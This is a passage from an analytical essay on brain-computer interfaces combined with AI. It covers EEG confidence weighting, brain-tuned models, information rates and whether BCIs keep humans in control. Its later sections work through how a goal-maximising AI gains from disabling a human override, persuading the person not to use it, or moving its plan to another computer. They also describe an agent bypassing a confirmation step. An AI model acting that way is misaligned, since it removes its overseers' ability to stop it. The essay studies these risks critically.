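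G = sign(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ)

where d is +1 for "bear" and −1 for "no bear".

In the experiment where ten isolated participants also rated their own confidence, individuals were wrong 22.6% of the time on average. The researchers formed groups afterwards by combining the recorded answers. Groups of every size from two to nine did better with the EEG-based weights than with a simple majority vote. The EEG-based weights did better than people's own confidence ratings in groups of two, four, six and eight, about equally well in groups of three and nine, and worse in groups of five and seven.

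Even-sized groups benefit most from weighting votes by confidence because they can tie. A simple majority vote breaks ties at random, whereas weighting favours the more confident side.

In odd-sized groups, the formula itself doesn't use all the information. Suppose two people answer "bear" with weights of 0.6 and one answers "no bear" with a weight of 0.9. The sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the group answers "bear". But if each weight is the true probability that the person is right, the errors are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds of a bear are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 4. The confident person is therefore probably right, and using ln(w/(1 − w)) as the weight would make the group answer "no bear".

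Valeriani and colleagues also tested seven pairs who saw each other's answer and confidence rating after every picture. Their first answers, given before they saw their partner's, were wrong 33.7% of the time. Unlike the isolated participants' confidence ratings, theirs didn't clearly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the EEG-based estimates did. The pairs and the isolated participants were different people, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that brain signals could be useful when other people, or an AI, may be influencing how certain someone says they are.

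Bhattacharyya and colleagues moved on to video, asking participants to decide whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. Ten people watched a dark corridor and ten others watched a simulated outpost at night. On average, individuals were right 79.9% of the time in the corridor and 85.7% at the outpost. The best system combined EEG, response time and stated confidence. It was significantly better than the same system without EEG for every group size from two to eight in the corridor task, and for five of those seven sizes at the outpost. The system could give a provisional answer as soon as the fastest person had responded, then update it every tenth of a second.

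A system that used only response time, with no EEG cap, also beat a simple majority vote. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend it as a fallback, though it is slightly less accurate. They acknowledge that computer vision might seem better for such tasks, but argue that a human must stay involved in military decisions that could kill someone. That reason would hold even if computer vision were more accurate.

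More recent studies examine teams that include an AI. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) examines drone teams in virtual reality, and *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) examines speed, accuracy and trust in human-AI teams. *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (2026) studies people under heavy mental load.

### Why a choice is not a plan

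All of these systems start from a question with a few known answers. An AI could put planning in this form by drawing up two plans and asking a person to choose one. But the AI would still do the planning, and if it were misaligned, both plans could be bad. This falls short of niplav's proposal, in which the person takes over the component most likely to go wrong.

Decoding a plan that the person made up herself is much harder, because the decoder is hard to train. Peixoto's decoder learned from many examples of "left" and "right", but a plan with ten steps, each chosen from 20 possible tasks, is one of about ten trillion, and nobody can record examples of them all. Conveying such a plan takes only 43 bits, which the monkey implant that Santhanam's group used to select targets could have conveyed in about seven seconds.

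Speech decoders avoid this problem because every sentence is made of the same small set of sounds. A decoder that recognises 39 phonemes can spell out a sentence the person has never said before. Neuroscientists have no comparable inventory of the parts of a plan, and don't know how the brain would combine them into something like "roof first, unless the grant is late". Electrodes also record current activity rather than everything a person remembers, and much of a long plan is probably inactive at any given moment. Someone thinking about the roof, for example, may not be thinking about the exams.

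Confidence is also harder to decode for plans. The Essex laboratory needed hundreds of trials with known correct answers to fit its estimates, but it may take years to learn whether it was wise to start with the roof, if it ever becomes clear. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested collaborative BCIs on perceptual choices between two options. They were working to extend their system to decisions that have no clearly correct answer and depend on earlier choices.

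### Whether the brain stores values separately

A designer might instead let the AI make the plans but have it read the goals for those plans from the person's brain. niplav doubts this would work, and cites a 2021 paper by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv for the possibility that the brain has no single place where it holds values.

In machine learning, one kind of agent estimates a Q-value for each action and picks the action with the highest one. Another kind adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly after each reward, without estimating what any action is worth. Both could learn to choose tea over coffee, but only the first contains a number for the value of tea. If the brain learns mostly in the second way, researchers can still describe a person's choices as if she assigned a value to each option, but they won't find those values in her brain.

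As evidence on the other side, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, varied with how much people valued different kinds of goods. This suggests that the brain compares them on a common scale. But the paper also warns that activity in a region doesn't straightforwardly reveal which mental process is occurring. A stronger signal might mean that the person wants something, or only that she is paying more attention to it.

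Even a reliable brain signal of value would reflect only what the person is considering at the time. To learn how she feels about a delay in the roof work, for example, the system would have to describe the delay to her and record her reaction.

### Training networks to predict brain activity

The second route uses brain recordings as training data, so no one has to be connected when the AI runs. In brain-tuning, researchers take a network already trained on ordinary data and train it further to predict how people's brains respond to the input it receives. They then test whether the network has also become better at ordinary tasks.

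*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) further trained two existing speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to autobiographical stories from a podcast. Each model received ten seconds of audio, to allow for the delay between brain activity and blood flow, and predicted activity at about 30,000 points in the brain's hearing and language areas. Training reduced the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded activity. The researchers trained on recordings from three people, about 16 hours each, and kept recordings from five others for testing.

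They measured the result as brain alignment. For each person, they fitted a simple linear model to predict brain activity from the network's internal numbers, then tested it on a story they had held back. The brain-tuned network needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original network's best alignment. With all the data, alignment rose by up to 50%. Further training on the audio alone produced no such gain, so the gain must have come from the brain recordings.

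The gains on ordinary tasks were more modest than these gains in predicting brain activity. Moussa and Toneva tested whether the network could recognise phonemes and distinguish three types of test sentence. Brain-tuning helped with both tasks, and helped more as the amount of data grew, but it only caught up with a cheaper method that trained the speech model on the internal numbers of Llama 2, an existing language model, without brain recordings. The paper describes the gains as semantic, or related to the meaning of speech, although both tasks mostly test its sounds.

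Brain-tuning has produced results in listening, but not in judgement or planning. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* found very little research on training models with signals from the brain regions that control reasoning. It names one exception, a 2025 study that used recordings from inside the cingulate cortex to guide a model in a decision-making task.

### The proposal to train on reasoning

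That paper, published in January 2026, proposes filling this gap but reports no experiment of its own. Everything people deliberately write or say originates in their brain activity, so the paper argues that a complete recording of the brain would contain all the text that AI companies train on, along with the hesitations, rejected alternatives and degrees of confidence that people don't write down.

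The argument is sound for a complete recording, but real recordings are far from complete. An fMRI scan may well contain less usable information about someone's reasoning than a paragraph they write about it. The paper accepts that reconstructing text from brain scans would make little sense, and suggests using brain data only where it is cheaper than behavioural data or where behaviour can't reveal the information.

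One of its two proposed methods adds a brain signal to the reward when companies train a model on people's ratings, much as others have done with error signals. The other, called chain of thought from human brain, is closer to input of cognition. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before it answers. Researchers would scan people while they solved problems, and estimate from the scans how reliable each person considered their current approach. A model would learn to use these estimates in its own reasoning:

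- If reliability is high, it continues along the same path.
- If reliability is low, it tries an alternative.
- If reliability is in between, it starts a separate piece of reasoning to resolve the uncertain step.

The paper notes that planning is hard to record because people may reason about a complex problem for hours or days, longer than anyone can stay in a scanner. It suggests recording short pieces of reasoning, some that break a problem into steps and some that solve a single step, and having the model combine them. It is not known whether what a model learns from puzzles lasting a few minutes would carry over to planning a year-long renovation.

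### Abilities that behaviour may not teach

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, try to identify the abilities for which brain data would be most useful. They use "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. They list six:

- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and knowing what one can and can't do
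- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the current one fails
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

They argue that AI systems are unreliable in these areas because text and images record the results of such thinking but rarely the process.

Mineault and colleagues draw some of their evidence from long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the task lengths, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 80% and to 50%. If a model had the same risk of failing in every minute, the first length divided by the second would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. This ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and Mineault and colleagues calculate 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks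 get longer, and they suggest that people achieve this by noticing and repairing their mistakes.

The human figure needs some caution. Mineault and colleagues fitted it to two points, a 50% success rate at about 90 minutes and a 20% success rate at 16 hours. On their curve, people would reach 80% success only on tasks shorter than four minutes. The low ratio therefore also reflects how often people fail at short tasks, which would not be useful to copy into an AI system.

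Their survey of existing data supports the narrower claim that suitable recordings are missing. They examined 21 datasets of intensive recordings from a few people and found that most covered vision and language, which AI already handles well. As a first test before anyone pays for more, they propose about 500 hours of recordings during tasks that demand the abilities AI lacks, roughly ten times what Moussa and Toneva trained on. They say it is an empirical question whether such data would teach a model metacognition.

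Besides brain recordings, the proposal calls for two other kinds of data: estimates from psychological models fitted to behaviour, and records of how people work, such as eye movements or what they say when asked to think aloud. Both are much cheaper than brain scans, so to be worth collecting, brain data would have to add something to them. The best evidence that it can comes from the Essex experiments, where EEG was used to estimate people's confidence, a form of metacognition. It improved the groups' decisions even when the system already had response times and people's own ratings. But the EEG came from people who were taking part in the decisions, and no model learned to judge its own confidence from it.

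Mineault and colleagues note that AI systems have needed only around two years to saturate recent tests of language and advanced reasoning. They accept that conventional AI research may fix the remaining weaknesses before neuroscience can have much effect, but argue that brain recordings would still be valuable for understanding human thought.

### A person who stays or a model that runs alone

An AI system that relies on a living person's brain for decisions has to wait for that person. If she needs an hour for each major decision, she can make about eight in a working day, while a model trained on brain recordings could make thousands and run around the clock. But if she is planning for a school and its grant falls through, she can rethink the entire plan and explain why. The model can also be given the news, but its response will depend on patterns from recordings made before anyone knew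 the grant would fall through.

A model trained on brain signals would not necessarily represent any one person's judgement. Moussa and Toneva got the best results by training one network on data from several people, which favours the patterns those people share over the patterns specific to each. A planner trained this way might be useful, but no particular person would have made or approved its plans.

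This is a serious drawback for niplav's purpose. The reason for using a human planner was that an AI planner might be misaligned, and a network trained on brain recordings is also an AI planner. It may have learned better habits from its training data, but niplav expects an imitation of a human to be much less trustworthy than an emulation of a whole human brain in unfamiliar situations, which long-term plans constantly run into.

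Designers could let the model handle routine questions and consult the person when its confidence is low. This would require the model to identify questions it can't answer reliably, but Mineault and colleagues report that current models consistently overestimate their own abilities.

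## What the combination can do that its parts cannot

To show that a BCI makes a person and an AI more capable together, researchers would have to measure the same task under four conditions:

- the person working alone
- the AI working alone
- the person and the AI together, using a keyboard, a mouse or ordinary speech
- the person and the AI together, using a BCI

The combination achieves something new only if a person and an AI linked by a brain-computer interface perform better together than either does alone. The interface itself contributes only if they also perform better with it than with a keyboard.

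None of the studies described so far covers all four conditions. Kao's group at UCLA and Downey's group compared BCI users with and without AI help, but did not test the AI alone or the AI with a mouse. Xu and colleagues compared an agent that trained alone with one that also learned from EEG, but they used key presses only to check how accurately people label moves. The experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing ordinary input with brain input. In it, agents trained on people's explicit choices did slightly better than agents trained on ErrPs.

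Including the missing conditions can change how a result looks. In the UCLA block task, the paralysed man and the copilot together probably did better than either could have alone. The copilot could move blocks but had no information about which one he wanted, and he couldn't steer well enough by himself. But he was paralysed only from the waist down, so he could presumably have clicked on the block and its destination with a mouse, and the same robot would then probably have succeeded far more often.

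### Restored abilities and new ones

For someone who can't type or speak clearly, the fair comparison is with whatever they used before, and there is good evidence of a gain. Casey Harrell went from six or seven words a minute to 56 with his speech implant. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two people with paralysis typed at up to 22 words a minute, nearly as fast as the average person texts. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink claims that participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

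These trials can't show whether an implant would help people who type and speak normally, because they enrol people who have lost one of those abilities. Researchers have tested non-surgical devices on healthy people, with poor results. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou, 2026), 48 people without disabilities clicked on targets with a mouse and with a commercial headband. In the two-dimensional test, they averaged 5.17 bits per second with the mouse and 0.43 with the headband.

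The headband reads mostly muscle and eye signals from the forehead, so this was hardly a test of brain signals. The participants also had years of practice with a mouse and only about an hour of training with the headband. But Pino and colleagues cite similar results for EEG, from 0.12 bits per second for a cheap single-electrode system to 0.82 for one that uses the brain's response to flickering targets.

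Neither device was tested with AI assistance. The UCLA copilot roughly doubled the rate of cursor control for participants without paralysis. If a copilot doubled the headband's rate, that rate would still be below 1 bit per second, and an AI could help the mouse user too.

### How many bits a choice carries

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits if the decoder never makes a mistake. For a decoder that does, *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* gives the standard equation, the Wolpaw formula. Written for a single choice, it is:

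B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

B is the number of bits per choice and P is the probability that the decoder picks the right option. Dividing B by the time each choice takes gives the information rate. If the decoder is always right, the last two terms are 0, and if it guesses at random, B is 0.

For seven goals decoded with 90.6% accuracy, about the level that Li and colleagues reached with NI-ACT, B is 2.81 − 0.13 − 0.56, or about 2.1 bits per choice. Errors on fewer than one choice in ten reduce the information per choice by about a quarter. With one choice per grasp and grasps that take up to 23 seconds, NI-ACT's information rate can be as low as 0.09 bits per second.

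Slow brain responses can limit the information rate even when accuracy is perfect. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* examines a system in which people select one of 36 characters by attending to flashes on a screen. A perfect selection carries 5.17 bits but takes at least 1.5 seconds, which limits the rate to about 3.4 bits per second. More realistically, a selection takes 3 seconds or longer, which lowers the limit to about 1.7.

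The formula assumes that:

- the person is equally likely to want each option
- the decoder is equally accurate for all of them
- wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options
- each choice is independent of the ones before

These assumptions can matter a lot. For the monkey implant that Santhanam's group tested, the formula gives 4.3 bits per second, while the group reported 6.5. One likely reason is that the decoder mostly confused neighbouring targets, so even a wrong answer indicated roughly where the monkey was aiming. If every error had landed on one of the correct target's two neighbours, the rate would have been 6.3.

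The number of bits in a choice also doesn't measure how important it is. Choosing between two surgeons carries one bit, the same as choosing between tea and coffee.

### Words, clicks and electrodes

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count about one bit per character of English, far less than a count of the keyboard's keys would give, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. Neuralink reports decoding speech at 75 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 6.25 bits per second, or 7.5 with spaces counted, so the rate is roughly 7 before subtracting anything for decoding errors.

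Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, according to a Neuralink figure cited in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Tesla Mag reports Neuralink's claim that several of its participants have reached this range with their implants, and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Mouse, Neuralink's figure | 8 to 10 |
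| Mouse, measured by Pino and colleagues | 5 to 6 |
| Neuralink cursor, Nick | Over 10 |
| Neuralink decoded speech, 75 words a minute | About 7 |
| Harrell's decoded speech at home, 56 words a minute | About 5 |
| Advanced typist, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Spoken presentation, 160 words a minute | 13 |

The two figures for a mouse show that the result depends on the test. Pino and colleagues divided the difficulty of hitting each target, in bits, by the time the movement took, rather than counting choices among N options. The table shows that the best implants are now in the same range as a mouse or a keyboard, but it isn't good enough to rank them.

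Neuralink's stated goal for speech is 140 words a minute, according to Tesla Mag. That is the pace of ordinary conversation, or about 12 to 14 bits per second. Musk, however, predicts that the implant's output will vastly exceed the fastest speech.

Manufacturers sometimes quote much higher rates. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims that the company's implant transfers more than 200 bits per second. That figure describes the device's capacity and doesn't show that a person could make choices that fast.

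### The case that people run at ten bits a second

Whether a faster interface would help depends on why people communicate so slowly. Musk blames the body: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister think the mind is no faster than the fingers.

They estimate how many different actions a person could choose from in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits. The estimate is also 10 bits per second for professional players of the fast computer game StarCraft, and 10 to 12 for people in laboratory movement tasks.

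All of these tasks involve the hands, so slow movement could explain the results. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for cases that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking and the rest solving. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits while looking, or 11.8 bits per second. If his hands were the main bottleneck, looking should have taken far less time than solving.

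Memory contests give similar rates. A record holder for memorising a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits is equivalent to 5 bits per second. Chess grandmasters consider lines of play one at a time, even though considering many at once would give them a huge advantage.

The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister can't explain why the brain uses so little of this. They do explain why people feel they think much faster than they can speak, a feeling they call the Musk illusion. A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it seems as if all of them were available at once. They predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone can already handle.

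They conclude that people with paralysis, most of whom can hear and speak, could direct an exoskeleton without brain surgery by speaking a few words and letting the machine predict the rest. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wasn't involved in the work, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can bypass the speed limit on conscious thought.

### Replies to the ten-bit argument

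The measurements in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The rate for reading English is 28 to 45, and one study of speech in 17 languages found 39, three times their estimate for a spoken presentation. They consider such differences minor because the gap they want to explain is a factor of 100 million. The difference between 10 and 40 bits per second would still be very important to someone deciding whether to get an implant. But a person who can speak can already send information at the rate of speech through a microphone.

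Other critics point to what people do without thinking about it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could involve much higher information rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics estimates such a rate at roughly 465 bits per second, based on recording 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second.

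The figure of 465 is an estimate of the rate needed to describe the body's positions. The person's decisions supply far less, because nobody chooses all those positions independently. Such a rate could be useful for an exoskeleton that has to move naturally, but it wouldn't help someone tell an AI agent which flight to book.

Angle mostly accepts the low rate for decisions but argues that people need high-capacity implants anyway, for two reasons. An implant has to record a lot of brain activity to find a simple choice in it, just as a speed camera has to take a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a licence plate. People also want to do things themselves, and telling a robot to play golf takes very few bits but is less fun than playing. Angle's company develops such implants, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but both points seem right to me, the first as engineering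 and the second from common experience.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every measurement used a natural body and a fixed task, so the evidence can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that the body has no way to express. Even the speedcuber had to take in the cube through his eyes and hold it in memory. Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question.

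Jiang still expects diminishing returns. An implant with more electrodes may detect several words that a person is considering, including some they would never say, so the person has to select and confirm more as the system detects more. Jiang also notes that the timing of brain rhythms has stayed much the same across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of thousands. One proposed explanation is that the brain has to keep pace with muscles, which work at similar speeds across mammals. If so, the brain did not evolve to produce a stream of intentions many times faster than the body can move.

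If an AI drafts text and a person only has to read and approve it, the limit on how fast they can express themselves is closer to reading speed, which is about three or four times typing speed by Zheng and Meister's figures. Bradford Smith uses Grok's drafts in roughly this way. Anyone with a keyboard can do the same, so most of that gain comes from the AI.

### How much time a faster interface saves

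Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to compare insurance policies. She thinks for 2 minutes about what she needs, types the request in 1 minute and waits 30 minutes for the agent to finish. An interface three times as fast as her keyboard would cut the typing to 20 seconds, saving about 2% of the 33 minutes. Even an instant interface would save only about 3%.

Agents can already take on much longer jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours.

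If the insurance agent became ten times faster, the whole task would take 6 minutes, and the same interface would save 11% of the time. But her thinking would account for a third of the total, and the interface would not shorten it.

The same difficulty comes up in arguments for using BCIs to keep people competitive with AI. *We have to Upgrade*, an online post, argues that humans need to become superintelligent and suggests that companies such as Neuralink are a step towards this. One commenter replied that the bottleneck seems to be how fast people think, not communication bandwidth, and that an AI trying to help would understand ordinary speech very well. The commenter also expected any enhancement available before human-level AI to keep people competitive for only weeks or months afterwards, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same.

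A task with many quick corrections is different. Suppose the woman and an AI are laying out a poster, and she makes 200 small changes, such as moving a picture slightly to the left. She takes 1 second to decide on each change and 4 seconds to type it, and the AI takes 1 second to carry it out, so all the changes take 20 minutes. Tripling her communication speed would save almost 9 minutes, or 44%. But dragging the picture with a mouse might save just as much, so a BCI would have to beat the best ordinary device for the job.

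Someone who has lost their voice can save time even on the insurance task. A 40-word request would take about 6 minutes at Harrell's old speed of six or seven words a minute, and about 43 seconds at 56 words a minute. The faster speed would cut the whole task from 38 minutes to about 33, or by 14%.

### When a person still improves an AI's result

These examples assume that the person's contribution is worth waiting for. The evidence on this comes from experiments with ordinary input. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which covers every condition in the four-way comparison except the BCI.

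The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

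Two of the tasks they describe illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If the person and the AI had made their errors independently on the hotel reviews, and someone had always known whose answer to use, the pair would have been right 88% of the time.

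A brain signal might add information that typing can't, such as an estimate of how confident a person is. The Essex experiments made such estimates from EEG, but only in groups of people, so they don't show whether the estimates would help a person and an AI decide whom to trust.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were older and could not generate text or images. The same researchers have since built an automated review that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

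The second figure draws on only 171 of the review's 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Some of the loss in both reviews may also be a statistical artefact, because they compare the combination with whichever party scored higher in the experiment, and that party sometimes scored higher by luck.

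Human-AI combinations did better, relative to whichever of the two performed best alone, when the person and the AI each handled a different part of the task. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, since tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence.

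When a person chooses a goal and a machine carries it out, the work is divided in this way. This differs from most of the tasks in these reviews, where the person and the AI both try to answer a question that has a correct answer. An AI can be better than a person at spotting fake reviews, but it can't know which cup she wants unless she somehow tells it. The 2024 review left out tasks that one party can't do alone, so the average loss it found doesn't apply to them.

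Letting a person overwrite an AI's decisions, as in niplav's input of policies, is more like the hotel review case. Where the AI is better at the task, the evidence suggests that the person's corrections would make the result worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that there can still be legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep a person involved, for example when the AI's values don't match people's.

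## Whether the human part keeps control of a more capable AI

A person may be worth keeping in an AI system even if her corrections make its results worse on average, because she might stop it from doing something people don't want. Musk has long given this as a reason to build brain implants. According to Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют*, he said in Dubai in 2017 that a fast connection to the brain would help human and machine intelligence reach a symbiosis and might solve the control problem. The control problem is how to keep an AI more capable than people from acting against their wishes.

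Whether the human keeps control depends heavily on whether the interface only reads from the brain or also stimulates it. The cursor and speech implants described so far only read, so an AI connected to one can influence its user only through ordinary means such as screens and speakers. An AI connected to a two-way interface can also stimulate the user's brain directly, bypassing the senses.

### The case for merging

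Tim Urban gave the fullest account of Musk's reasoning in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay based partly on interviews with Musk. Musk told Urban that people who type with their thumbs are too slow for an advanced AI to bother with, and that "the AI is just going to go by itself". He argued that with a much faster connection, the AI would no longer be something separate that might turn on people.

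Musk compared the AI to a third layer of the brain. The limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives, makes a person hungry, and the cortex works out where to find food. People experience both as themselves. He expects that someone whose AI solves a problem will likewise think "I got it". He also imagines billions of such pairs making decisions about the future together, so that no single person or AI could dominate the rest.

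Others stress more practical benefits. In his talk *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Tom Burns explores whether BCIs could let people oversee an AI in real time and intervene faster. OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express intent. For example, a brain signal might show that a manager who approved an agent's plan is uneasy about one step, even if she didn't think to type that.

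Altman hopes for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". That would help with control, but connecting two parties doesn't make them care about each other. niplav objects to Musk's comparison because the limbic system is not a more intelligent system with different goals from the cortex. The two also depend on the same body and die together, whereas an AI on a company's servers would survive its user.

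If the AI's suggestions felt like the user's own thoughts, she might find them harder to correct. She can reject a bad suggestion on a screen because she knows it came from the AI. Giving billions of people these AIs would not spread power very widely if the AIs all ran on a few companies' servers.

### A faster connection to a growing AI

niplav's central objection is that most proposals for merging only speed up what a person can already do with a keyboard. If a BCI doubles the speed at which people supervise an AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or as capable.

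Suppose an AI's output doubles every T months and a person tries to check all of it. An interface that lets her check k times as fast offsets that growth for T log₂ k months. If T is six months, doubling her speed offsets six months of growth, and making her ten times as fast offsets about 20. This objection concerns only the amount of work to check, so it applies to current agents as much as to an AI with its own goals.

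niplav concedes that more interaction can sometimes make a real difference. If a bank transfer becomes irreversible after three seconds, a person who can object within two seconds has control that a slower person lacks. She also doesn't need to check everything if she can tell which steps are dangerous. But a stop button may be just as fast, as the comparison of ErrPs with key presses suggested, and she still has to notice the problem before she can object.

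A read-only interface speeds up only her response, because she still has to read the agent's plan or watch what it does to notice a problem. niplav suggests that a person connected to an AI might be able to follow its reasoning in real time and spot undesirable thoughts, including attempts to hide something. That would be a new kind of oversight, but unless the person could follow the reasoning on a screen, it would require a device that writes to the brain, which would give the AI more access to the person it was supposed to obey.

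Faster interfaces would also help people making AI more capable. niplav sees no reason to expect safety researchers to get the devices first, unless a company reserves them for safety work.

### Why an AI might remove the override

When brain signals are used as input for policies, a person can override the AI's choice of action. An AI that maximises a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this. Suppose completing its plan is worth 10 points, and there is a 20% chance that the person will block the plan and leave it with nothing. Its expected score is 8 points. If it can disable the override at a loss of half a point, its expected score rises to 9.5 points.

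A better BCI gives the AI more incentive to remove the person's veto, because it lets her block the AI's plan more reliably. The AI doesn't have to dislike anyone to have this incentive. Altman made a similar point in *Machine Intelligence* (2015), writing that an AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, without caring about them either way.

Engineers could put the override in separate hardware that the AI can't change. This would help against a weak system, but a more capable one might persuade the person not to use the override, or continue its plan on another computer. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximiser.

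An AI that wants what the person wants, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to let her override it. Suppose its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 6 if the AI goes ahead regardless, but 8 if she knows which case it is and can block a bad plan.

This works only if the AI can read her veto accurately. If the decoder misreads her answer with probability e, whether she wants to proceed or stop, obeying it has an expected value of 8 − 10e. Obeying the signal is worse than ignoring it when the error rate is above 20%. The 75% accurate ErrP decoder considered earlier would give 5.5, so even an AI whose only goal was to do what she wanted would do better to ignore that signal and ask her another way.

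Current agents don't fit niplav's assumption of a maximiser very well. They are neural networks that companies have trained to follow instructions, and "stop" is another instruction, so the argument about fixed goals doesn't show that they will resist an override.

A weaker form of the objection still applies to them. An agent told to book a flight before the price rises may treat a slow confirmation step as an obstacle and look for a website without one. Its developers have to train it to respect a veto even when that means not finishing the task, because a brain implant can deliver the veto but can't enforce it.

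### Competing with AI that doesn't wait

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages reproduced in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that implants giving a person a computer's memory, arithmetic and data transmission would let them radically outperform an ordinary brain. He argues that sending more data into the brain would do little good unless almost all the machinery that makes sense of the data were upgraded too. An artificial replacement for that much of the brain would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

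niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter is about ways to reach superintelligence and doesn't ask whether people would control the result. But the slow brain creates a problem for control too. Suppose two companies run otherwise identical trading systems, and one of them has a connected person approve each decision. If the AI takes a second per decision and the person takes a minute, the company that keeps her needs about an hour to make 60 decisions, while its rival needs a minute. The first company may lose its customers or remove her, even if its AI is perfectly obedient.

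Urban pointed out to Musk that a person with an implant would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That reply is weak for tasks where most of the time is spent thinking rather than communicating.

Carl Shulman, who expected enhancement to keep people competitive for only weeks or months, thinks the human contribution would become negligible. He wrote in his *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) that human-AI cyborgs would become "basically AI systems". Another comment on *We have to Upgrade* mentions the idea of cyborg periods. Under this idea, people start out better than AI in each field, then people and AI do best together, and finally AI does best alone. Merging would then give people a competitive advantage only during the middle period, which may end much sooner in trading than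 in diplomacy.

People could make only a few important decisions, such as whether the company should trade in a new market, and let the AI make the rest. This reduces the delay from waiting for human decisions, but it also gives people less control. Governments could instead require every company to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, so that no company gains an advantage by removing people from them. The rule would have to bind foreign competitors as well, and a company could satisfy it with a person at a keyboard, without using brain signals.

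Musk himself now appears to doubt that humans will still be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post summarising his interview with The Economist. He reportedly compared the future gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and proposed that competing labs review each other's models before release.

### When the interface writes to the brain

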